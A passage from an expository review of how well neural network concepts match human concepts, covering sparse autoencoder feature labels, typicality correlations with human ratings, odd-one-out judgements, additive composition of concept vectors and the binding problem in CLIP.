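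Someone still has to name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) does this for an image model, using the images with the highest values for each feature as its reference images. Researchers also use this approach with other methods. Fel and colleagues interpret each CRAFT concept from the image crops in which it is most present. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) illustrate their model's learned concepts with the images that activate them most strongly.

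Naming a category from its strongest examples can make it seem narrower and more uniform than it is. For example, typical vehicles have much more in common than atypical ones, so a definition of vehicles based only on cars and trucks would be too narrow.

Suppose the ten images that activate a feature most all show golden retrievers, but the feature also responds moderately to other dogs and weakly to foxes and fur coats. The label "golden retriever" fits all of the top ten but few of the other images. "Dog" fits the images with moderate activation better, and "fur" may be the only label that covers the whole range. The category's boundary is also unclear. Any activation above zero could count as membership, but people might draw the line elsewhere.

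Chanin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most studies mainly examined the examples that activated a feature most strongly, and that this could be misleading. More rigorous studies had measured precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit its name. Very few had measured recall, the share of things fitting the name that activate the feature. Both measures include middle and low activations, and recall also counts things that fit the name but don't activate the feature.

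The "starts with S" feature scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines how often it is active for wrong words and how often it misses right ones. A feature that was never active for a wrong word but missed about a third of the right ones would get the same score. Its strongest examples could all be words that start with "S", and a reader who saw only those examples couldn't tell that "short" was missing.

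Across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found that the letter features' precision and recall depended on sparsity. When few features were active at a time, the letter features were usually right but missed many words. They missed fewer words when many features were active, but also responded to more wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples did better than any of the letter features.

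*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tests feature names more directly. One language model writes a description of a feature, and a language model then uses the description to predict which pieces of text will activate the feature. The description "golden retriever" would do badly if the active examples came from the feature's whole activation range. The difficulty of the test also depends on the inactive examples, because a word that starts with "s" is easier to tell from a random word than from a word with an "s" in the middle.

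Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for feature names in a similar way. They consider a name weakly supported if the only evidence is selected activating examples, moderately supported if it predicts the feature's response to new positive and negative examples, and better supported if it also distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

We may learn little about a network even from features that are easy to name. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the pattern of activity had to stay random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the normal ones 0.90. The two kinds were also almost equally good at predicting known properties of the input and at changing the model's output. Perhaps the inputs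 that most strongly activate almost any direction resemble one another enough for people to name it.

The same study tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right concepts. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real network's activations, but this kind of test is hard to replace because nobody knows a real network's true features.

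The results also depend on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, in which a version that keeps a fixed number of features per input recovered 98 per cent of the true features when that number was 20 and 23 per cent when it was 50. Researchers have no list of true features for a real language model, so they can't check the setting this way.

Simpler methods often do as well as sparse autoencoders, or better, when people already know which concept they want. In one benchmark of ways to make a language model answer in a chosen language, taking the difference between two average activations, in effect a concept vector made from two prototypes, scored 84.5. Applying the same idea to sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. In classification tests, sparse autoencoders looked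 better than ordinary activations until researchers used an equally good method to combine information from the whole text for the ordinary activations.

Even a successful intervention may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model did not use before the edit. Someone who saw only the changed answer would have concluded that the edited direction was part of the model's usual calculation.

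Sparse autoencoders remain useful for some purposes. For example, removing the features that identify a text's language has improved searches across several languages. Sparse autoencoders can also help researchers explore a model when they don't yet know what to look for, which is where concept vectors and bottlenecks do worst. A feature found this way is best treated as a hypothesis, because researchers still have to test whether its name predicts how it behaves on inputs that weren't used to choose the name.

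## Whether models show human typicality

Models' scores for items usually agree somewhat with human typicality ratings, but correlations range from about zero to above 0.8. Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers extract a score from the model and what they compare it with.

### The usual test

There are three common ways to score how typical an item is for a model:

- Classifier confidence: show an image classifier a photograph of a banana and read off its score for "banana".
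- Closeness to the class mean: average the activations for many bananas and measure how near a new banana is to that average. PCX does something similar with the contributions of concepts.
- Similarity to the category word: compare the embedding of "robin" with the embedding of "bird".

The first two are more similar than they seem. A classifier's score for a class is usually a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, so the weights for that class act rather like a stored prototype.

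The last two usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

In an invented example, "bird" is at (3, 4), "robin" at (4, 3) and "penguin" at (5, 0), all with a length of 5. The robin's similarity to "bird" is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the penguin's is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60, so the robin counts as more typical.

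Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, then compares the model's order with people's. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

If people rank four birds as robin, sparrow, hawk, penguin and a model ranks them as sparrow, robin, penguin, hawk, every bird is one place out. The correlation is then ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ 60 = 0.6. We can't expect a model to reach 1, because even two groups of people don't agree perfectly. Many studies therefore report a noise ceiling, which is the best score possible given how inconsistent people's answers are.

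### Early results

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) collected 16 new photographs for each of eight everyday categories, such as bananas, pillows and teapots. Thirty people rated how typical each photograph was of its category, following Rosch and Mervis's instructions. The average ratings were very consistent, correlating at 0.92 between random halves of the group. The researchers then tested three image classifiers trained only to name what a picture showed. The classifiers' scores had average correlations of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.63 with the human ratings.

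An older computer-vision method, which used simple hand-designed features, reached a correlation of only 0.28. When Lake and colleagues scored images by closeness to the class mean, the correlation rose steadily from the early layers to the last, where it was again 0.67. Averaging many pictures is therefore not enough to produce human-like typicality, because it also matters how the network represents them.

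The correlations behind these averages varied widely between categories. For the classifier AlexNet, the correlation was 0.84 for coffee mugs and 0.21 for teapots. With only 16 images, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in 20, so the teapot results, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.38, are weak evidence of any agreement.

Some of the disagreements are informative. People seem to have judged bananas against an ideal yellow one without spots, but one classifier scored a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as one like that. People found bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, while the classifier ranked them the other way round, perhaps because its training images included surprisingly few bed pillows.

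Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested models that had learned only from text. Their first test was whether a model gave a higher probability to an item's membership of a category when the item was typical. The second was whether typicality affected the probabilities when a model extended new information about an item to its whole category. Both tests showed a modest match with people. The best of the 19 models had correlations of about 0.40, according to Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*

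Vemuri and colleagues compared language and vision models on 27 categories. The language models' average correlations with human typicality ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.43, and the vision models' from 0.01 to 0.15. GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, did almost as well as the best language model.

The vision results look much worse than those of Lake and colleagues, but the two studies measured typicality differently. Lake's participants rated photographs of individual objects. Vemuri and colleagues used the share of people who named an item when given 30 seconds to list a category's members. People probably name birds that they often hear or talk about, and text contains much more information about that than pictures do.

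Combining a vision model with a language model raised the best average to 0.50, but the researchers fitted new weights for each category, and adding a second predictor can't make such a fit worse.

The same study tested CLIP, the network behind many recent concept bottleneck models. The correlation was 0.41 when the researchers compared words with words, 0.27 when they compared images with images, and about 0.1 when they compared images with the category word. Those bottleneck models use the last comparison for their concept scores, so a high score for "bird" may be a poor guide to how typical a bird looks to people.

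### Prototypes, exemplars or boundaries

A correlation with human typicality ratings doesn't show whether categories are based on prototypes, exemplars or boundaries. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by applying three rules to the activations of five image networks. The prototype rule scores an image by its closeness to the category's average, and the exemplar rule by its closeness to the category's stored members. The boundary rule scores an image by how far it lies on the category's side of a flat boundary, so extreme examples score highest, as they do with a concept vector.

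The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 30 to 33 people looked at five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. Inbar and Golan used 785 of the categories. Each set of five has 20 possible answers, so a random guess is right 5 per cent of the time. The best combination, the prototype rule with a network trained to classify images, was right 15.3 per cent of the time. The noise ceiling, found by predicting one person's answers from everyone else's, was 32.75 per cent, so the combination got a little over a third of the way from chance to the ceiling. The network in that combination was trained on the image collection that supplied the researchers' category examples, which may have helped it.

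No combination was significantly better than all the others, so the result does not settle the debate between prototype and exemplar theories. When the researchers simulated answers from one of the 15 combinations, that combination predicted the answers clearly better than the rest, so the combinations do make different predictions. They therefore tied because people's answers didn't fit any of them closely.

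The boundary rule was by far the best at classifying images but no better than the others at predicting typicality. A model can evidently learn which things belong to a category without learning which ones people consider good examples.

### Matching categories, different rankings

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in language models. They digitised the ratings from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which gave them 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

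For each item they took two kinds of embedding. A static embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for a word before any processing. A contextual embedding is the list a later layer computes for the word in a sentence, here "This is a robin" or the equivalent for another item.

They first used k-means to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched those categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, and BERT-large, a fairly small model from 2018, reached 0.60. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer by its match with the human categories.

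The figures for static embeddings are harder to interpret because the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the detailed results list values of 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.1 for most of the newer models.

Shani and colleagues measured typicality by the cosine similarity between each item and its category word. The next table shows how these similarities, computed from the static embeddings of some of the models, correlated with people's ratings.

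| Model | Rosch's 1973 study (48 items) | Rosch's 1975 study (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen1.5 (32 billion parameters) | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

BERT is an encoder, a model that represents each word in a text using the words on both sides of it. Llama and Qwen are decoders, which predict the next word from the words before it. Most decoders had correlations below 0.15 on the two larger sets. Encoders still did better when Shani and colleagues compared families of models with matched training data. The researchers suggest that understanding and generating language may need different mechanisms.

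The table suggests another explanation. A word2vec model consists only of static embeddings, so they must hold everything it has learned, whereas a large decoder can develop a word's meaning in dozens of later layers. Long words also cause difficulties. Llama splits the average item into 2.2 pieces, and the researchers averaged the pieces' embeddings, though they found no link between the number of pieces and the results.

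Shani and colleagues tested later layers, using the one that gave the best clusters in each model. Typicality correlations were mostly weaker there. CLIP's fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on the smallest set and BERT's from 0.38 to −0.12. A few models improved, including Microsoft's Phi-2, which rose from −0.06 to 0.33. The layer that best separates birds from furniture may not be the one that best ranks birds by typicality, so another layer might have given higher correlations.

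The correlations may also be low because the researchers seem to have pooled items from different categories. They mark values as small as 0.09 as statistically significant, which would take hundreds of items. For example, three fruits might have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to "fruit", and three weapons similarities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to "weapon". If people rank the items in each category in the same order as the model, and give the fruits the same three ratings as the weapons, each category has a correlation of 1. The correlation for all six items together is only 0.48, because every fruit is closer to its category word than any weapon is. Vemuri and colleagues avoided this by calculating a separate correlation for each category.

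*From Tokens to Thoughts*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has other limits. It covers only models whose internal numbers are public, which excludes the leading commercial models. Its typicality test uses only one measure, cosine similarity. In the main text, the test compares each item with the category word, but in the captions to the detailed results, it compares each item with the centre of the category's items. Vemuri and colleagues tried both comparisons on their language models and found little difference.

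### Whether people's categories are inefficient

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress their categories more than people do. They score any way of sorting items into groups by

L = complexity + β × distortion

where β is 1 in the main analysis and a lower L is better. For n items,

complexity = log₂ n − (sum over groups of size × log₂ size) ÷ n

This is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Eight items in a single group give 0 bits. Two groups of four give 3 − (8 + 8) ÷ 8 = 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3 bits.

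Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Suppose four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11. Grouping 0 with 1 and 10 with 11 gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 0.25, so L is 1.25. Grouping 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 gives the same complexity but a distortion of 25, so L is 26.

The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend toward statistical efficiency, while people keep the finer distinctions that make concepts useful.

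This comparison favours the models. Their clusters come from k-means, which works by reducing this kind of distortion. People's categories have no embeddings of their own, so their distortion can only be measured with distances in a model's space, which people never used to form the categories. Almost any human categories would therefore come out worse. It's also unclear what a low L is good for, since L didn't correlate significantly with 13 models' scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

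Other researchers find human categories close to optimal. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) measured how well vocabularies balance complexity against accuracy in conveying what a speaker perceives, and found that colour names across languages were nearly as efficient as possible. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to other domains, including household containers, whose names overlap and vary between speakers. L has no term for communication and puts each item in exactly one group, so it doesn't reward human categories for communicating efficiently or for overlapping.

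*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) applied the communication standard to language models. The models varied widely when naming colours in English, but larger ones trained to follow instructions were closer to English speakers and more efficient. To imitate cultural change, the researchers also had models learn random systems of invented colour names and pass them on over many rounds. The systems became more efficient, as they do in such experiments with people.

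Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal systems found among people. The other leading models in the study converged on low-complexity systems. This is better evidence of excessive compression than the comparison of L, but it covers only colour.

### Concepts derived in context

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement with people. The researchers gave a model several descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the activation from which the model predicted "moon" as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat". Given 24 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced the right word 89 per cent of the time.

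The representations did better than FastText, a set of static word embeddings, on three tests.

| Test | Llama 3, in context | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two words' meanings are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Choosing the odd one out of three objects | 52% | 43% |
| Putting objects in the category with the nearest prototype | 91% | 78% |

An exemplar rule did about as well as the prototype rule on the last test. Xu and colleagues also predicted people's ratings of objects on particular features, such as how fast various animals are. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation was 0.82, and 48 were above 0.5. The weakest was for clothing rated by age.

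Differences between the models can't fully explain why these numbers differ from Shani and colleagues', since both studies tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In Shani's study, that model's typicality correlations were about 0.15 for static embeddings and between −0.11 and 0.05 at the layer with the best clusters. Much of the gap must come from the methods. Xu and colleagues obtained the representations differently and compared them with different human judgements. A model could represent that cheetahs are fast without representing how typical people think they are of animals. Testing Xu's representations against Rosch's ratings would separate the two explanations, but neither study did this.

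Static embeddings may be partly to blame, since Xu and colleagues found that they mainly reflect how strongly words are associated. "Nest" is closely associated with "bird", though a nest is not a kind of bird, and "robin" might be close to "bird" partly because the two words appear in the same sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because word2vec has the same weakness and still did better than Llama 3 in Shani's comparison.

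Similar ratings don't guarantee similar underlying representations, either. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people fairly well on direct ratings of sentences, but much less well on the patterns of similarity among those sentences. Xu and colleagues add that a model doesn't necessarily use the representations they derived when it generates ordinary text, so an explanation based on those representations could look very human and still be unfaithful to the model.

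### The odd one out

Asking people to choose the odd one out of three avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways. The largest collection of such answers, THINGS, has about 4.7 million, all concerning photographs of 1,854 objects. People agree with one another on about two thirds of the choices. A model's prediction usually depends on the similarity S between each pair, and the odd one out is whichever item is not in the most similar pair:

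P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc) ÷ (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Xu and colleagues report a score of 52 per cent for Llama 3, a little over halfway between chance (33 per cent) and their estimated ceiling (68 per cent). The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which is understandable because it learned only from text.

The odd one out can depend on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With invented similarities of 2 for canoe and cart, 1 for dog and cart and 0 for dog and canoe, the formula gives the dog a 0.67 probability of being the odd one out. When a picture of a deer is shown alongside them, people choose the canoe instead. If the deer raises the similarity of dog and cart to 2 and lowers that of canoe and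 cart to 1, the canoe's probability becomes 0.67.

Born and colleagues' model makes such changes by calculating

similarity of i and j in context c = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of the two images and A_c is a table of weights computed from the context image. This resembles the context model of Medin and Schaffer, in which a mismatch counts for more on a dimension that has the person's attention. Born's model can stretch the space in any direction, however, while people tend to shift attention among a fixed set of dimensions.

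Allowing for context improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent over a model that ignored it, and it did so in all six versions of the image networks tested. The original participants had chosen the two pictures most similar to a central one, and the researchers turned these choices into odd-one-out questions with the central picture as context. Some improvement was therefore almost inevitable, because a model without the central picture lacks part of the question.

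The model also learned its weights from human answers. Such fitting can improve predictions, but Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show that it also makes the network most like people harder to identify. They fitted 20 image networks to the THINGS answers, using a table of weights to rescale and mix each network's activations. Then they used one fitted network to generate artificial answers, fitted all 20 to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the network that generated the answers predicted them best.

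The network that had generated the artificial answers came first less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand answers, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million. A version of CLIP often came first when another network had generated the answers.

The likely reason is that fitting pulls all the networks towards the same human-like arrangement of objects. Networks that had to change a lot to match people were especially hard to identify afterwards. Less fitting makes the networks easier to tell apart but lowers their accuracy. Lake and colleagues did no fitting to human ratings, so their correlation of 0.67 is stronger evidence of a real resemblance than the same figure from a heavily fitted model.

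### Typical events

Some researchers use "typicality" for events instead of members of a category. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked how likely one event is given another. When people thank their boss, for example, it is typical for them to mean it and atypical for them to be in tears. How likely something is in a situation can differ from how good an example it is of its category. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but it is one of the birds people are most likely to see in Antarctica.

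The study had 330 people rate a typical and an atypical follow-up to each of 2,354 events, with three people per question, and put the same questions to ten models in 28 configurations. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Only GPT-5.4 with extra reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical (0.43) and atypical (0.51) follow-ups. Chi and colleagues conclude that most models don't share people's common-sense knowledge of what is typical.

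That may be too harsh, because kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same. If people and a model each call 90 per cent of events likely, and agree on 90 per cent of all events, chance agreement is already 82 per cent and kappa is only 0.44. Many of the questions were also borderline. At least two of three people rated the typical follow-up as likely and the atypical one as unlikely in only 36 per cent of the newly written pairs. Some of the disagreement with models may therefore reflect uncertainty among the people.

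*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) examined the probabilities that 35 language models gave to sentences about typical, atypical and impossible events. It found that these probabilities don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A sentence can have a low probability because the event is rare, because it can't happen or because the words seldom occur together. Human typicality ratings are similarly ambiguous, since people give low ratings both to atypical items and to items they know little about.

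## Whether machine concepts combine

A network may rank robins above penguins as examples of birds, as people do, without anything like people's ability to understand "small white bird" from its parts. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, for example, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to extract a vector for white birds and another for small birds from CLIP. Each vector picked out suitable photographs, but their sum did not pick out small white birds.

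### Adding concept vectors

Stein and colleagues call concept vectors compositional if the vector for a combined concept is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts:

R(A and B) = w₁R(A) + w₂R(B)

R(A) is the vector for concept A, and both weights are positive. An item's score for a concept is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the concept's vector. If the equation holds, an item's score for the combination is also a weighted sum of its scores for the parts. If the weights were the same for every phrase of a given type, this would meet both of Del Pinal's conditions for prototypes.

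The researchers group mutually exclusive concepts into attributes. Red and blue come under colour, and cube and sphere under shape. Their vector for "red" is the average embedding of all the red things minus the average embedding of everything. In pictures of simple shapes, the colour vectors were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the shape vectors, but not to one another.

This is to be expected. If red things include as many cubes as spheres, shape tends to cancel out of the average for "red", and colour cancels out of the average for "cube" in the same way. Within one attribute, such as colour, the vectors add up to zero if the colours are equally common, so they can't all be at right angles to each other.

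Stein and colleagues built a method on this pattern, called compositional concept extraction (CCE):

1. Look for a small set of dimensions in which the embeddings form clear clusters. The method alternates between clustering the embeddings and adjusting the dimensions to make the clusters more distinct.
2. Treat the centres of the clusters as the concepts of one attribute, such as red, green and blue.
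3. Remove those dimensions from every embedding.
4. Repeat the search in what remains, to find the next attribute.

Because of step 3, concepts from different rounds are always orthogonal. The user has to choose the number of attributes and the number of concepts in each.

To test the vectors, the researchers used an item's scores for the simple concepts to predict whether it had the combined concept. They evaluated the predictions with mean average precision, which is 1 if every item with the combined concept ranks above every item without it. The bird photographs had labels for colour and size, and the statements had labels for topic and truth. A language model, rather than CLIP, processed the statements.

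| Source of the vectors | Simple shapes | Birds | True and false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| ACE | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

CCE matched the labelled averages on simple shapes, but PCA did slightly better than CCE on birds, and ACE, the clustering method, did slightly better on statements. On those two sets, CCE scored only a little over halfway from random vectors to the labelled averages, which themselves combined imperfectly.

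A second measure rebuilds each embedding from the vectors of its concepts and calculates the remaining error. CCE did have the lowest error of the extraction methods on all three sets, though only narrowly for statements (3.689 against 3.708 for the next best method). This measure shows how much of an embedding the concepts account for. The ranking test is closer to what psychologists ask people to do.

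### New combinations

A network could pass these tests without combining anything. Suppose a layer has four units, one each for red cubes, red spheres, blue cubes and blue spheres, and each unit responds only to its own combination. A red cube is then (1, 0, 0, 0), a red sphere (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Subtracting the average of all four vectors from the average of the two red ones gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼) for "red", and the same calculation gives (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼) for "cube". These two vectors are exactly orthogonal, and their sum, (½, 0, 0, −½), ranks red cubes first, even though the network has only stored four unrelated combinations.

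Stein and colleagues' proof that different attributes are nearly orthogonal makes a similar assumption, that each combination has its own random vector. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a network builds combinations from parts. The sum can also point in a quite different direction from the combination's true vector. In the example, the cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector for red cubes, measured from the same average, is 0.82. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would be 0.43.

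A stricter test is to leave one combination out of the examples, as Gareth Evans suggested for speakers of a toy language. If we calculate a vector for "red" from red spheres alone and one for "cube" from blue cubes alone, their sum in the four-unit network has nothing in common with the vector for a red cube, whereas in a network that represented colour and shape separately, the sum would still point towards it.

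Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what a class of models can do with combinations they have not met. These are kernel models, which respond to a new input according to its similarity to training examples, much as exemplar models do. The inputs have separate parts, and their similarity depends only on how many parts they share. When an input has two parts, the model's response to a new combination must have the form

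response = value of the first part + value of the second part

For a combination seen in training, the model can add a third value specific to that pair, so it can learn any training set. This value doesn't help with a new pair.

Such a model therefore cannot do some simple tasks. Suppose items A and D belong to different groups, and the model should give a positive response to two items from the same group and a negative one otherwise. The responses to (A, A) and (D, D) should both be positive, and those to (A, D) and (D, A) both negative. But each pair of responses adds up the same four values, so the two totals must be equal, and no choice of values can make one positive and the other negative.

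The proof concerns models whose internal representations stay fixed during training, so the limit may not apply to other networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory described the behaviour of several kinds of deep network on tasks that addition can solve. Even on these tasks, the networks sometimes failed on new combinations because they had partly memorised the training pairs or relied on shortcuts.

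### Pet fish as a sum

Addition does better on the example that critics of prototypes made famous. Let the vectors for "pet" and "fish" have length 1 and be orthogonal, and let both weights be equal. The sum has length √2, so an item that scores 0.6 for each part has a combined score of

(0.6 + 0.6) ÷ √2 ≈ 0.85

A guppy can therefore be a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. Unlike fuzzy logic's minimum rule, addition doesn't limit the combination to the lower of the two scores. A score of 0.85 for one concept and 0.6 for another may not be directly comparable, but the ranking of items shows the same pattern:

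| Item (invented scores) | Pet | Fish | Pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Trout | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Odd-looking pet fish | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

The guppy comes second as a pet and second as a fish, but first as a pet fish.

In the table, addition also wrongly ranks the dog, which isn't a fish, above the odd-looking pet fish. Stein and colleagues argue that if two orthogonal vectors each rank their own concept perfectly, their sum will rank the combination perfectly. This can fail when an item has one concept very strongly and lacks the other.

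People also overextend combinations, but within limits that a plain sum lacks. Hampton's composite prototype model would rule out the dog because it has no gills. His membership equations also include a product. Multiplying the scores here gives a more sensible order, with 0.36 for the guppy, 0.16 for the odd-looking fish and 0.09 for the dog.

A sum cannot supply emergent attributes either. If the direction for "lives in a tank" is orthogonal to both "pet" and "fish", it is orthogonal to every weighted sum of them. The average embedding of photographs of pet fish would probably reflect the tanks, so it would differ from the sum. A network that departs from addition may therefore combine concepts more as people do, which is a reason not to treat a perfect score on coloured shapes as the ideal.

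Addition with equal weights ignores word order, as does pooling features. Unequal weights could distinguish "dog house" from "house dog", but only by making one more dog-like and the other more house-like. They would not represent whether the dog lives in the house or the house is for the dog. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot separate "(small blue) car" from "small (blue car)", or explain why a hot dog is not a dog that is hot.

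Simply adding vectors also involves no step like Kamp and Partee's rescaling, so the same vector for "small" must be used for both elephants and birds.

### Concepts inside other concepts

"Robin" and "bird" don't fit this division into attributes. They can't be alternatives within one attribute, because every robin is a bird. If they belonged to different attributes, their vectors would be orthogonal, and an item that scored 0.9 for "robin" could score at most 0.44 for "bird".

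Nested concepts therefore need vectors that point in similar directions. Suppose the vectors for "robin" and "bird" have a similarity of 0.8. Adding them with equal weights gives a vector whose similarity to "robin" is 0.95, so "a robin that is a bird" would mean something slightly less robin-like than "robin", even though the two phrases logically cover the same animals.

Similar directions do not guarantee that membership carries over from one level to the next. If "car seat" and "furniture" each have a similarity of 0.8 to "chair", their similarity to each other could be as low as 0.28. With a cut-off of 0.6, a car seat would then count as a chair and a chair as furniture, but a car seat would not count as furniture. This agrees with Hampton's finding about people, but would be a serious fault in a model of biological classification.

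### Which feature belongs to which object

Combining concepts is harder when a scene contains several objects. Adding the vectors for everything in a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere gives

red + cube + blue + sphere

If a model represents a scene by adding the vectors for its features, a blue cube and a red sphere give the same total as a red cube and a blue sphere. Working out which features belong together is called the binding problem. People usually solve it easily, but in 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt found that people who briefly saw several coloured shapes sometimes combined the colour of one with the shape of another.

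One solution is to multiply colour and shape instead of adding them. The result can be pictured as a table with a row for each colour, a column for each shape, and a 1 in the cell for each object. The first scene fills the cells for red cubes and blue spheres, and the second fills those for red spheres and blue cubes. The tables differ, even though their row and column totals, which are all that addition preserves, are the same. Symbolic computer programs have built-in ways of binding, but Russin and colleagues point out that standard deep networks do not, so they have to learn to bind from data.

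In the usual test, CLIP must choose between two captions for a picture, one correct and one with the objects' features swapped. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, ran this test on simple shapes and two sets of computer-generated animals. CLIP chose the correct caption 56 per cent of the time for the shapes and 51 and 50 per cent for the two sets of animals, when guessing would give 50.

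They then looked at the image and text embeddings separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear classifier to identify its colour or other attribute in scenes with two objects, and tested it on pairings missing from its training set. The classifiers were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time for images and 99 to 100 per cent for text.

The researchers compare these figures with random guessing among all the attributes, which would be right 12 or 25 per cent of the time. A more demanding comparison is a classifier that detects which two colours are present but not which object has which, and is right about half the time. The researchers also trained versions of CLIP to identify attributes without linking them to objects. Classifiers still reached 66 per cent on those image embeddings and 85 per cent on the text embeddings, possibly because some information about the pairings survived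 the training. The result for images is therefore more convincing than the result for text.

A search task supports the view that CLIP's image embeddings encode which colour belongs to which shape. The pictures contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained a single red sphere. The other objects already included both its colour and its shape, but a linear classifier on the embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80 per cent of the time in pictures with up to 35 objects.

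So CLIP's failure seems to arise when it compares images with text. To check this, Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform its text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on the caption test rose to between 94 and 97 per cent. CLIP probably fails because its original training rarely required it to reject a caption with the right words in the wrong pairs.

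A concept bottleneck model that relies on CLIP for its scores could therefore score "black wings and a white belly" just as highly for a bird with white wings and a black belly as for one that fits the description.

### How much binding an activation contains

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits of information. They define it as how much an activation reduces uncertainty about which objects are in a scene:

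binding information = H(objects) − H(objects given the activation)

H stands for uncertainty. Some of this information comes from knowing which features are present, so the researchers also calculate how much remains after accounting for that.

Their test pictures each contained 18 objects, chosen from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The uncertainty was 39.9 bits for the objects and 7.0 bits for the features, which left 32.9 bits for how the features were bound into objects. They trained several kinds of classifier to recover this information from DINOv2, an image network that produces one summary activation for the whole picture and a separate activation for each small patch.

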